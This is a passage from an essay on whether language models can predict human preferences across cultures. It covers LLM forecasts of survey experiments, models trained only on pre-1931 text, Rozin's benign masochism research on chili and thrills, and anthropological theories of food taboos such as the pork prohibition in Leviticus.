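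Researchers who work with many countries often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They use survey answers from some countries and test the model on the countries they held out. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models on past experiments and tests them on entirely unseen studies. This method shows whether what a model learned in fine-tuning carries over, but it doesn't show that the model knew nothing about the held-out cases. If a researcher holds out Nigeria, the model has still processed Nigerian newspapers, novels and football forums in pretraining. To fully withhold Nigeria, a developer would have to remove all of that and pretrain the model from scratch, at great expense, and might have to remove text from Ghana and Benin as well.

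### Experiments on Americans

The largest test on unpublished results is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, for which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues at Stanford collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, researchers show different groups of people different texts, such as two arguments for the same policy, and then ask everyone the same questions. The effect of a text is the difference it makes to the average answer.

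The team had GPT-4 play many different imaginary Americans, each of whom read one of the texts and answered. They then subtracted the average answer for one text from the average for another to get a predicted effect. In the working paper, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects, which equalled or beat the human forecasters. For unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90.

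The figure for unpublished studies matters most here, because GPT-4 could not have memorised those results. It is higher than the figure for published studies, but the unpublished experiments were a different set and may have been easier to predict, so the gap doesn't show that contamination hurts prediction.

The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It counts a study as new only if nobody had published or publicly posted it by GPT-4's cutoff, and the correlations for these studies remained high. It also adds a harder test, with 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations there were lower, though still about as good as those of pooled expert forecasts. They may have been lower because, in a collection of 70 unrelated experiments, a forecaster can improve the correlation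 somewhat just by knowing which kinds of experiment usually have large effects. This helps less in a megastudy, where the treatments often share a goal.

A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right. If the real effects of three texts are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 similarly predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology explains in a commentary on the *Nature* paper. Bickley also notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

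All of this concerns the effects of reading something, which differ from taste. It also concerns a country whose people have posted a great many of their opinions online.

### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues tested preferences more directly in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (May 2026). People read two short life stories and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story described someone's work, family, friends, hobbies and death in three to five paragraphs. A research assistant had written the 28 basic stories by early November 2022, before many people used language models, and the economists later edited them.

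The team then varied the stories at random. The main character could die at any age from 60 to 90 and earn anything from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical income for the job. The year of death also varied, and some stories included a sentence about hardship at work or about good health before the final illness. This produced 21,270 different pairs. The team removed people who rushed or seemed to be using AI, and others whose details it could not match to the census data used for weighting. That left 2,907 Americans, who made 29,748 choices. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's best model, chose between the same pairs before anyone had published the human results.

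GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program could do the same by usually picking the more popular story. Suppose that in every pair 80 percent of people prefer the same story. Two people picked at random will then agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A program that always chose the more popular story would agree with a random person 80 percent of the time, and one that chose it in only nine pairs out of ten would still agree 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Individual people do worse because many have minority tastes or click carelessly.

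Abdel Haq and colleagues dealt with this by separately estimating how noisy people's choices are, how much people truly disagree, and how often GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference. People who returned for a second survey saw one pair again, which gave a simple measure of the noise. The team estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in roughly 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

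They also measured trade-offs, which a model can't get right just by noticing which story sounds happier. Because age at death and income varied independently, the choices show how much extra income makes up for a shorter life. For example, if losing five years of life makes a story less appealing by as much as losing $10,000 of annual income does, people value each year of life at $2,000 of annual income. For longevity and for hardship at work, GPT-5.4's values were within 50 percent of the human ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. In the example, a value within 50 percent would be between $1,000 and $3,000. The estimates for the other attributes were too imprecise for a useful comparison.

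The timing makes it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 had memorised the answers. But economists have published estimates of what people will pay for a longer life for decades, and novels, obituaries and advice columns are full of opinions about which lives went well. GPT-5.4 turned descriptions into numbers, as the imaginary model did with Finnish liquorice. People nearly everywhere prefer a long, comfortable life to a short, hard one, so a predictor that knew only this shared pattern might also have done well. Testing whether GPT-5.4 can predict anything culturally contingent about these choices would require giving the same stories to people in, say, Japan and Nigeria and seeing whether the model predicts the differences.

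Finding the majority's choice is also easier than reproducing the opinions of a population. If 65 percent of people prefer one story and every simulated person prefers it, the model gets the majority's choice right but misses the 35 percent who don't share it. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report from the Pew Research Center, found that simulated surveys of Americans made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Accuracy also depends heavily on the topic. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, found that language models contain considerable predictive information about some economic variables and much less about others. Accurate predictions about life stories therefore don't guarantee accurate predictions about liquorice, even among Americans.

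### Models trained on old text

A researcher can't turn a modern model into a model from 1930 by telling it to forget everything after that year. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is connected to a question only through cause and effect. If a modern model is asked to play a 1930 grocer and say whether Americans will ever eat raw fish, it may well say yes and give reasons that no grocer had at the time.

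The alternative is to pretrain a model from scratch on old text alone. This is expensive, and nobody does it to withhold text about Nigeria, but it is a practical way to withhold everything after a given date because books carry dates. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model as of April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They taught it to converse using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. TypewriterLM, from Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff of 1913, the last full year before the First World War. Its corpus has about 54 billion tokens, nearly 98 percent of them from one collection of scanned books from Harvard's libraries.

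Both teams measured how improbable their models found later events. They took a short description of an event, added up the penalties for each token, and divided by the length of the description:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length in bytes

In English text, a byte is roughly one letter. For a 100-letter description, an increase of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to 10 bits, so the model assigns that description about a thousandth of the probability it otherwise would.

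Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. For the models trained on old text, surprise was again higher for events after their cutoffs, but it stayed fairly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size to TypewriterLM. The Llama result makes it unlikely that surprise rose in the other models just because later events are harder to put into words.

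These measurements are good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work, but we can't infer much from them about how well the models foresee later events. A 1930 model may assign a low probability to a description of a moon landing because of the landing itself, or because of words like "astronaut" and "NASA". The levelling off might mean that the 1990s were no harder to foresee than the 1960s, or that the vocabulary was already about as unfamiliar as it would get. A fairer test would compare two statements in nearly the same words, one true and one false, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability.

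### How the future leaks in

A scan of an 1880 novel may include newer text, such as a modern introduction, a later editor's footnotes, a library stamp or the words "Digitized by Google". Other documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but one version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

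Modern information can also leak in during post-training. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers, and after this training a smaller version of talkie answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a passage of old text, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A modern model still helped select the examples and wrote some of the questions. Luo and colleagues also tested for leaks by asking models trained on old text about events after their cutoffs. A model that can explain such an event and give the right year was almost certainly trained on material from after its cutoff.

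Information about later tastes that leaks into the training data would be much harder to spot than mentions of later presidents, because it may contain no name or date for a filter to catch. For example, the modern preface to a Victorian cookbook might mention that readers today will find the puddings heavy, which would give the model a hint about twentieth-century tastes.

### Can old text predict later tastes?

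Several experiments with these models test related abilities, but not this question directly. The *Chronologic* benchmark tests how well models represent the period their text comes from. In one part, Underwood and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to a real answer from a period text with the probability it gave to wrong or anachronistic answers. On questions that ask for a missing sentence or phrase, talkie was right 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for a twin with the same design trained on modern web text. Training on old text therefore makes a large difference to how well a model fits its period, although commercial models still wrote better period answers when the team let them write freely.

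Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then guess whether the model would call various contested situations morally good, bad or neither. People who had talked to talkie became less inclined to think that the past was more moral than the present. The experiment studied people alive today, and Yakura and colleagues are clear that talking to such a model does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

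Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text can handle something that text never covered, in this case programming. They showed the models a few examples of Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new programs. The models solved some one-line problems. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size.

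None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict what people would later like or approve of, but such a test seems feasible. A researcher could list tastes and moral attitudes for which polls or sales figures exist from several decades, and write each as a pair of statements, such as "Americans will come to enjoy raw fish" and "Americans will never come to enjoy raw fish". The researcher could then see which statement talkie assigns a higher probability to.

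The questions would have to be chosen carefully, because a researcher today would pick raw fish knowing that it caught on, while nobody in 1930 would have thought to ask about most of the tastes that later changed. If every question were chosen this way, a model that leaned towards "yes" on any odd suggestion would seem accurate. The list would also have to include foods that never caught on and attitudes that hardly changed, and the model would have to beat a rule that always predicts no change.

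A failure would also be hard to interpret. If talkie failed to foresee sushi, the reason could be that writing up to 1930 contained no clues, or that talkie was too weak to use them. Talkie is small by current standards, and much of its text is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that training on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30 percent of the performance achieved with human transcriptions of the same books, or 70 percent after simple cleaning. Talkie also does worse than its modern twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only about halves the gap. Testing a series of models of increasing size would help separate the two explanations. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

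## Benign masochism: enjoying pain, fear and sadness

Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilies hot, activates the same receptor in the mouth as scalding heat, so a harmless bite of chili feels like a burn. Well over two billion adults enjoy chili, though someone who knew only about this effect would probably predict that people would avoid it. A liking for chili is therefore harder to predict from the food itself than a liking for ice cream.

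Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the change from disliking such a sensation to liking it a hedonic reversal. He explains many of these reversals as benign masochism, which means enjoying an experience that the body first treats as a threat, while knowing that it is safe. On a roller coaster, for example, the rider's heart pounds as if the car were about to leave the track, but the rider knows that the harness is locked and that the last group got off safely. The rider would stop enjoying the ride if it seemed dangerous. In Rozin's view, people enjoy noticing that their body has been fooled, a pleasure he describes as "mind over body".

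### How people come to like chili

Rozin developed the idea partly while living for a month in a village of 1,500 people near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. Families there put chili in nearly everything savoury, and he found that children began to like it at four or five, as he recalled in WNYC's *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?* (2015).

*The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (Rozin and Schiller, 1980) combined observations like these with interviews and taste tests in Mexico and the United States. According to *Spicy Personality* (Uçuk and Spence, 2026), a review of research on chili, the participants were 63 villagers, 57 students and Hispanic Americans in the United States, and 265 Mexican children who took a short preference test. The Mexicans ate chili about three times a day and the Americans a few times a week, but most people in both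 groups liked it. Eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chili seemed to be enough to make people like it.

Rozin and Schiller found that people who like chili still feel the irritation, and like the same sensation that puts other people off. Repeated exposure does dull the burn, and Uçuk and Spence give this desensitisation a large role. Desensitisation could explain why someone tolerates a hot cracker, but not why they would choose it over a plain one.

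The village dogs and pigs ate chili every day too, because they lived on leftovers. Rozin offered some of them a choice between a plain cheese cracker and one with hot sauce, and could not find one that preferred the sauce. He took this as a sign that the reversal requires a human ability to recognise a false alarm. But when Rozin and the chimpanzee specialist Keith Kennel had a caretaker offer two chimpanzees increasingly hot crackers, both came to prefer them to plain ones, according to Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010). The preference lasted for months and carried over to a different hot cracker. Galef's *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant* found that rats, too, can be influenced by company, preferring a companion's diet for more than a month after eight half-hour meetings. The village pigs presumably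 had no trusted caretaker handing them chili, so their lack of preference for it may reflect how they got it as much as an inability to recognise a false alarm.

### Twenty-nine unpleasant pleasures

*Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (Rozin, Guillot and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same pattern outside food. The team surveyed 243 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania and 147 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated how much they liked various activities from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as I like anything"). The team dropped tobacco because many people had never tried it, leaving 29 activities.

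They had expected most of the activities to fall into eight groups, so that someone who liked one activity in a group would tend to like the others. They tested this on 26 of the activities, leaving out three, including gory films, that did not clearly belong to one group. The eight groups fitted the answers well. The table gives one activity from each group and the percentage of people who rated it above 50.

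| Group | Activity | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Sad music | 61 | 50 |
| Burn | Spicy food | 65 | 64 |
| Fear | Thrill rides | 74 | 55 |
| Disgust | Disgusting jokes | 53 | 27 |
| Pain | Painful massage | 63 | 41 |
| Exhaustion | Feeling physically exhausted | 68 | 48 |
| Alcohol | Beer | 51 | 41 |
| Bitterness | Unsweetened coffee | 31 | 26 |

These percentages probably overstate how common benign masochism is, because people may like an unpleasant experience for other reasons. Beer may make them cheerful, and exhaustion may make them feel they have earned their dinner. Even with spicy food, only about 42 percent of each sample rated the burn in the mouth above 50, so many people seem to like the food more than the pain. But some people did enjoy the bodily signs of distress. Half of the students liked their heart pounding when they were frightened, and more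 than half liked crying at sad films.

Individuals differed widely. Ratings tended to cluster at the extremes, and 43 percent of people gave smelly cheese a 0. Women liked sad things more than men did, and men liked beer and scotch more. People who liked one group of activities were somewhat more likely to like the others, but the correlations ranged only from 0.11 to 0.47. The correlation between fear and burn was 0.25, so enjoyment of being frightened accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in enjoyment of the burn. Personality questionnaires don't predict this much better. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* lists an American study in which a measure of sensation seeking correlated at 0.24 with liking the burn of a spicy meal.

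The average ratings were much easier to predict. Across the 29 activities, the students' averages correlated at 0.90 with the online workers' averages, although the workers rated most of them about ten points lower. But everyone in the survey was American. Rozin and colleagues were confident that more people enjoy chili in Mexico than in the United States and expected the other activities to vary between cultures too, but they did not measure these differences.

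### Just below the limit

If people enjoy the alarm, they should like it strong, as long as they can still bear it. In the earlier chili research, people in both countries ate crackers of increasing hotness, and many preferred the level just below the one they found unpleasant or refused to try. This is unusual, because with most foods liking falls gradually once there is too much of something.

In 2013 the team asked 66 of the online workers directly whether they agreed with statements such as "My favorite roller coaster is the scariest I can put up with." People who disliked an activity skipped its question, which left 48 to 58 answers for each. Among those who answered, 59 percent agreed about roller coasters, 43 percent about chili burn, 37 percent about sad music and 24 percent about painful massage. Agreement was higher among people who had rated the activity above 50, at 82 percent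 for roller coasters and 67 percent for chili burn, but only 29 percent for massage.

For most of the activities, a majority did not say that their favourite level was close to their limit. The samples were also very small, and people may not know their limit until they reach it. The crackers are better evidence because people actually ate them. A haunted house study described in *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes* used heart rate monitors and found that visitors enjoyed themselves most at an intermediate increase in arousal. This would fit Rozin's prediction only if that level was close to the point at which visitors would have left.

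### Other explanations

People might enjoy the relief more than the pain. *The positive consequences of pain*, by Bastian, Jetten and colleagues, reviews experiments in which people felt good when a painful sensation suddenly stopped, and more so when the pain had been worse. Pain also makes the body release its own opioids, which can dull pain and increase pleasure. Asking people how they feel while their mouth is still burning can separate relief from benign masochism. Rozin and two colleagues did this every ten seconds for the first minute and every thirty seconds after that. According to Uçuk and Spence, the flavour of the cracker had gone after about two minutes, leaving only the burn, and whether people found it appealing depended on how much they liked chili. Relief therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the pleasure that Rozin describes could still come from opioids.

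Another explanation is social signalling, in which people eat painful food to show that they are tough or that they belong. Uçuk and Spence connect chili with machismo in Mexico and describe how social media challenges have turned eating very hot food into a public performance. Rozin gives an example of signalling without enjoyment. In a Korean restaurant in New York, he and his wife insisted on a dish that the waiter had warned them about, then forced it down because they had "established [their] credentials".

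A researcher could test the signalling explanation by letting people choose between mild and hot food in secret. If signalling were the main reason, far fewer people should pick the hot food. Signalling seems a poor explanation for the village, since eating chili can't set anyone apart where everyone over five eats it. It may more often explain why people start eating chili than why they continue. Rozin thinks social pressure gets people through the early, unpleasant attempts, as it does with smoking.

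Many psychologists emphasise distance when explaining why people enjoy sad films and music. Viewers who watch as observers enjoy sad films more than those who feel the events are happening to them. Rozin and colleagues accept this but think it is incomplete, because distance explains why sadness in a film doesn't hurt much but not why anyone would seek it out. The two accounts are hard to tell apart, since both predict that people will enjoy a film less on learning that the death in it was real. A better test would weaken the bodily reaction without changing the story, for example by giving viewers of a horror film a drug that slows the heart. If they enjoyed the film just as much, the pounding heart would not be an important part of the pleasure. Sadness may not fit Rozin's theory very well, because tears at a film are not obviously a response to a threat.

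### What the principle predicts

A predictor that knew human biology and Rozin's principle that people can enjoy safe threats, but nothing about any particular society, could predict that some people everywhere would hurt or frighten themselves for fun. Rozin reports that they do, in a teaching clip from the publisher Macmillan. The predictor could also predict that these people would stop if the danger turned out to be real.

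But the principle does not determine which safe threats people can learn to enjoy. Nobody seems to like nausea, even on a boat they know is safe. Rozin and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to feel sure that discomfort in the gut is harmless. They may be right, but they already knew that nobody likes nausea when they proposed this, and a known result is easy to explain, as it was with ice cream.

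The predictor would do even worse at predicting which threats a given society adopts. Nobody in Thailand had tasted a chili before Europeans reached the Americas. The plant spread through Europe, Africa and Asia from the sixteenth century, and it became a major flavouring in West Africa, South Asia and much of Southeast Asia but not in northern Europe. Thais today eat spicy food more often than Japanese people do, and want it more. Chili is equally safe in all these places and activates the same receptor, so the principle can't explain the difference. Climate explains less of it than people once thought.

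The choice of which foods to eat with chili seems more arbitrary. Rozin's lecture slides, *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, report that 54 percent of American college students ate chili on pizza and 47 percent on meat or fish, but only 4 percent on fruit and 4 percent on sweets. In Mexico, street vendors sprinkle chili powder on mango, and children buy chili-coated sweets. Danger doesn't seem to explain the American pattern, since chili is no more dangerous on mango than on pizza.

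A reader of the written record could do much better, because research on how people acquire the taste links what they eat to what they like. If children usually come to enjoy the chili their family serves, a text about what families serve is evidence of what they enjoy. In his diary entry for 15 January 1493, which Rozin quotes in the same slides, Columbus wrote that the local people ate nothing without chili and thought it very wholesome. He did not mention whether they liked the burn, but a reader who knew about hedonic reversals could infer that most adults did.

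The same reasoning helps a little with the settlers' bear fat, since people who eat something for years often come to like it, whatever made them start. But the inference can fail, as it did with the generations of children who took cod liver oil every day and still hated it.

### What language models have been tested on

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether language models can predict which painful, frightening or sad experiences people in different societies enjoy. The chili case therefore shows only what a model could infer. The closest research is on mixed emotions, and most of it tested models that are now old.

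*Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural (2023)* tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on six situations that can cause both pride and shame, such as receiving an award in front of co-workers. The researchers expected more pride in English and more shame in Japanese, but the probabilities GPT-3 gave to emotion words did not consistently follow this pattern.

*Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) gave five models a survey based on one that Japanese and American participants had answered. Of the seven differences checked between the two groups, four models got the direction of three right and three wrong, and GPT-3.5 got four right and two wrong. The difference closest to benign masochism was that Japanese participants reported more good and bad feelings together after a success than Americans did.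 None of the models reproduced it. This is weak evidence against the models, because the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard among the human participants, and the models answered about newly written situations, not the ones the participants had answered about.

A more recent study, *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and a larger human sample, comparing six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The European Americans expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness. The Latin Americans did the opposite. All six models gave both groups the Latin American pattern, so they were wrong about the European Americans. This mistake is surprising because European Americans have written so much of the internet. The reason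 might be that developers train assistants to be warm, but the experiment did not test this. The models' simulated people also gave answers that were far too similar, which would be a serious fault in predicting tastes that divide people, such as the taste for smelly cheese.

How people express an emotion is different from whether they enjoy it, so a model could fail these tests and still know who likes horror films. *Tears or Cheers? (2026)* might be a better starting point. It presents a benchmark of 10,962 items in seven languages, limited to situations that provoke different emotions in different cultures, so a model can't do well just by knowing the shared pattern. It found that using the right language did not guarantee that a model would predict the right feeling.

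### A test with invented activities

A researcher would learn little by asking a current model to predict the 2013 ratings, because the paper has been online for years and people have also written a lot about chili and roller coasters. A better test would use invented activities that nobody has rated.

One might be a chair that drops three centimetres at random moments while the sitter reads. Another might be a headset that plays the wearer's own heartbeat slightly too fast. A third could be a bench whose alternating warm and cool bars feel burning hot to the hand. The list should also include activities that are unpleasant but not threatening, such as sorting buttons for half an hour, because Rozin's principle gives no reason to expect anyone to enjoy them.

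People in perhaps ten countries would then try each activity several times over a few weeks, because hedonic reversals take time. Descriptions alone wouldn't be enough, since few people would guess from reading about chili that they would come to like it. To test the principle itself, the researcher could tell half the participants at the start that the equipment had passed every safety check, and tell the other half only at the end. The equipment would have to be safe for everyone, and those told at the end would have to agree beforehand that the researcher might withhold some details.

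Participants should rate how pleasant and how unpleasant each activity was in two separate questions. A single scale would give the same middling score to someone who was bored and someone who was both terrified and delighted. Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, show how much this can matter. They tested a program that used emotion labels to classify tweets as positive or negative. Among the clearly positive or negative tweets, those with conflicting labels made up only 9 percent but accounted for about 55 percent of the errors.

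The model would predict the average ratings in each country before any of this data existed. It might well be fairly good at predicting which activities people like most overall. In a related task, *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) had models predict which of two plant-based foods a tasting panel would rank higher. The best model was right for 66.1 percent of pairs, about the same as the typical panel member's 65.0 percent. But a model could rank foods this way without knowing anything about how societies differ.

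The researcher should score cross-cultural accuracy separately, by checking whether the model predicts how preferences between items differ across societies (the item-by-society interaction). For example, the model might correctly predict that Mexican participants would prefer the dropping chair to the headset by a wider margin than Japanese participants would. Its predictions should also be more accurate than those of a simple rule that estimates each country's ratings from its neighbours' ratings. Ideally, they should also be more accurate than the predictions of some people who grew up in those countries.

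Even a well-run test would leave out the effect of tradition. No society has a custom of sitting in dropping chairs, so the ratings would reflect people's general attitudes and whatever the chair reminded them of. Chili became part of Thai cooking over centuries, as parents fed it to children who later fed it to their own, and a few weeks in a laboratory can't reproduce that. The models trained only on old text may be more useful here. Uçuk and Spence date the growth of spicy food in the United States and Britain to the middle of the twentieth century, well after talkie's 1930 cutoff. A researcher could ask talkie which Western countries would take to chili, although there would be only a handful of countries to check its answers against, and many of them influenced one another.

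## Taboos

People learn to refuse food that would nourish them. Observant Jews and Muslims turn down pork, many Hindus turn down beef, and most French people would turn down dog. Virtually all human societies have food taboos, according to *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from rural Ghana. How many of a society's taboos could someone work out without being told them?

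### Taboo, law, disgust and etiquette

A taboo is a socially enforced prohibition that provokes disgust, fear or condemnation when broken. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, add that people learn taboos from one another, and that the punishment they expect may be supernatural.

Officials enforce laws, and breaking a law doesn't necessarily shock people. In Britain, parking on a double yellow line is illegal but hardly taboo, while eating dog is legal but would horrify most people.

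People can feel disgust without any rule. Haidt, Rozin and colleagues (1997), in *Body, Psyche, and Culture*, list seven kinds of things that disgust Americans, including some foods, body products and contact with death. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, many women find the smell of all fish disgusting in early pregnancy. Henrich and Henrich found no connection between the foods that disgusted these women and the foods taboo for them. A taboo can also exist without disgust. For example, someone who keeps kosher may love the smell of frying bacon.

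Breaches of etiquette make a person look rude or clumsy, but the line between etiquette and taboo is vague. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that a man should wait for a woman to extend her hand as an example of a taboo, though many people would call it etiquette.

### The pig in Leviticus

Leviticus, the third book of the Hebrew Bible, lets the Israelites eat land animals that have cloven hooves and chew the cud, such as cattle, sheep and goats. The pig has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud, so it is unclean.

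In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that the animals forbidden in Leviticus violate a classification. The food rules come with a command to be holy, which she took to mean being whole and keeping different kinds apart. Leviticus also forbids crossbreeding cattle, sowing a field with two kinds of seed and wearing cloth made of two materials. The Israelites lived off their herds, so their model of proper meat was an animal with cloven hooves that chewed the cud. The pig was forbidden because it has cloven hooves but doesn't chew the cud. Water animals needed fins and scales. Hopping locusts were acceptable because hopping is a proper way to move on land, but crawling creatures were not.

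On this theory, someone who knew how a society sorts animals could infer that it forbids the ones that don't fit. Douglas expected that if penguins had lived in the Near East, the Israelites would have ruled them unclean as wingless birds. The ostrich, which is on the forbidden list, fits this idea, but the eagle and the raven are also on the list, and they can fly. Douglas declined to interpret the birds because the translation of their names is doubtful, though she suspected that a better translation would show them to be odd in some way.

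Critics usually object that an analyst who already knows which animals are forbidden can nearly always find a classification they violate. Douglas also agreed with an earlier scholar that the rule about hooves and cud generalised from what the Israelites already ate. If so, they may have avoided pigs first and produced the classification afterwards, and an observer who knew only their other ideas about animals could not have inferred the taboo. Animals that don't fit a classification are also not always forbidden. Elsewhere in the book, Douglas describes how the Lele of Central Africa treat the pangolin, a scaly mammal that climbs trees, as a source of fertility, and how initiates of a cult ceremonially eat it.

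Douglas later changed her mind about what the biblical rules meant. In *Leviticus as Literature* (1999), she argued that the Israelites modelled the land animals they could eat on those they could sacrifice, and that harming the other animals was abominable, though the animals themselves were not repulsive. *Mary Douglas et la Bible* (2014) sees her later work on the Bible as a break with her earlier approach, not just a development of it. Douglas answered criticism of the new reading in *Jacob's Tears* (2004), and Robert Alter, who reviewed the book, found her restatement of the argument "highly effective". Still, Hendel and Olyan, in *Beyond Purity and Danger*, describe the 1966 essay as her best-known work on the Bible.

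The pig is a failed cow in one theory and a protected creature in the other, but both predict that the Israelites don't eat it, so the list of animals alone cannot show which theory is right.

### What a pig costs

In *Cows, Pigs, Wars and Witches* (1974), the American anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that food taboos follow the ecological drawbacks of producing the food. Cattle, sheep and goats turn grass, which people can't eat, into meat and milk. Pigs do poorly on grass and compete with people for grain. They also need shade and something wet to wallow in when it's hot, are hard to drive over long distances, give no milk or wool, and don't pull ploughs. As the forests of the Near East shrank, pigs became harder to keep, but people still found pork delicious. Harris thought that a flat ban protected people from a temptation that would have badly harmed the community.

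If he was right, a predictor could work out many of a society's food rules from its rainfall, vegetation and livestock. A language model might know all three without ever having encountered the rules.

However, the expense of raising pigs explains why people would keep few of them, not why anyone would forbid them. Harris's answer was that pork was tempting, but plenty of foods are both expensive and tempting without being taboo. His theory also doesn't explain the rest of the list well, because nobody had to feed the hare or the rock badger. And the Philistines, who lived on the coastal plain near the Israelite highlands, ate a good deal of pork in the early Iron Age, judging by the bones archaeologists have found at their cities. The plain and the hills are different environments, so this does not refute Harris, but it suggests that ecology doesn't fully explain the taboo.

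### Eating differently from the neighbours

Perhaps the Israelites avoided pork partly because the Philistines ate it. The idea that food rules set a group apart is very old. The medieval philosopher Maimonides thought that some of the stranger biblical laws, such as the one against cooking meat with milk, were meant to separate the Israelites from pagan worship. Douglas objected that the Israelites had also adopted pagan customs, including animal sacrifice. A theory that treats Israel as "a sponge at one moment and as a repellent the next" has to explain which customs Israel absorbed and which it rejected.

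Costly signalling is a more specific version of the idea. Anyone can say they are loyal to a group, but giving up pork for life is hard to fake, so other members have reason to trust the person who does it. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) tested a related prediction on 83 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices of their members, including giving up certain foods, tended to last longer. That fits the theory, but communes with unusually committed members could have both demanded more and lasted longer. The theory also doesn't explain why the forbidden food was pork, since giving up lamb would have been at least as great a sacrifice.

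If a taboo marks the border between two groups, it will be wrong to guess that people eat what their neighbours eat, although that is a good first guess about cuisine. To predict such a taboo, a model needs information about which neighbours a society wants to be unlike, and a history of wars and conversions might be more useful for this than cookbooks.

### Why meat?

Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete compared the food taboos of 78 cultures in *Meat Is Good to Taboo* (2003). The taboos were mainly on meat, even though people prize it. Neither Douglas's theory nor Harris's obviously predicts this, since plants can also be hard to classify or take a lot of resources to grow.

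In Fessler and Navarrete's explanation, people acquire aversions to meat easily because it is more likely than plants to carry parasites and germs. Suppose a man eats turtle and is violently sick. He may avoid turtle for years, and people who watched may pick up the aversion from him. Those who find turtle revolting also dislike seeing others eat it. Once most people avoid turtle, avoiding it starts to seem like the right thing to do, and the aversion becomes a rule.

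The 78 cultures, like neighbouring cuisines, are not independent cases, and the comparison can't show that individual taboos began in this way. But the explanation can still help predict taboos. Ruby and Heine (2012), in *Too close to home*, add that people rarely consider eating scavengers, carnivores or animals they associate with filth, and often have taboos against eating animals that live in the home. Someone who knew that a society kept dogs indoors could reasonably guess that it had a taboo against eating them.

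Food taboos tend to apply to meat, but they also apply to other foods. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* reviews research from Africa and Asia in which pregnant women avoid milk, eggs, nuts and fruit as well as fatty meat. *Food taboos* describes people in Papua New Guinea who think menstruation keeps women in a permanently "runny" state and do not let them eat juicy bananas, red forest fruits or fresh meat.

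### Poisonous fish in Fiji

According to theories of cultural evolution, useful prohibitions can spread without anyone knowing why they are useful. Children first copy their parents, and some later copy people who seem especially healthy, successful or knowledgeable. If women who avoid a poisonous fish raise healthier families, others will tend to imitate them, whatever reason the women give for avoiding it.

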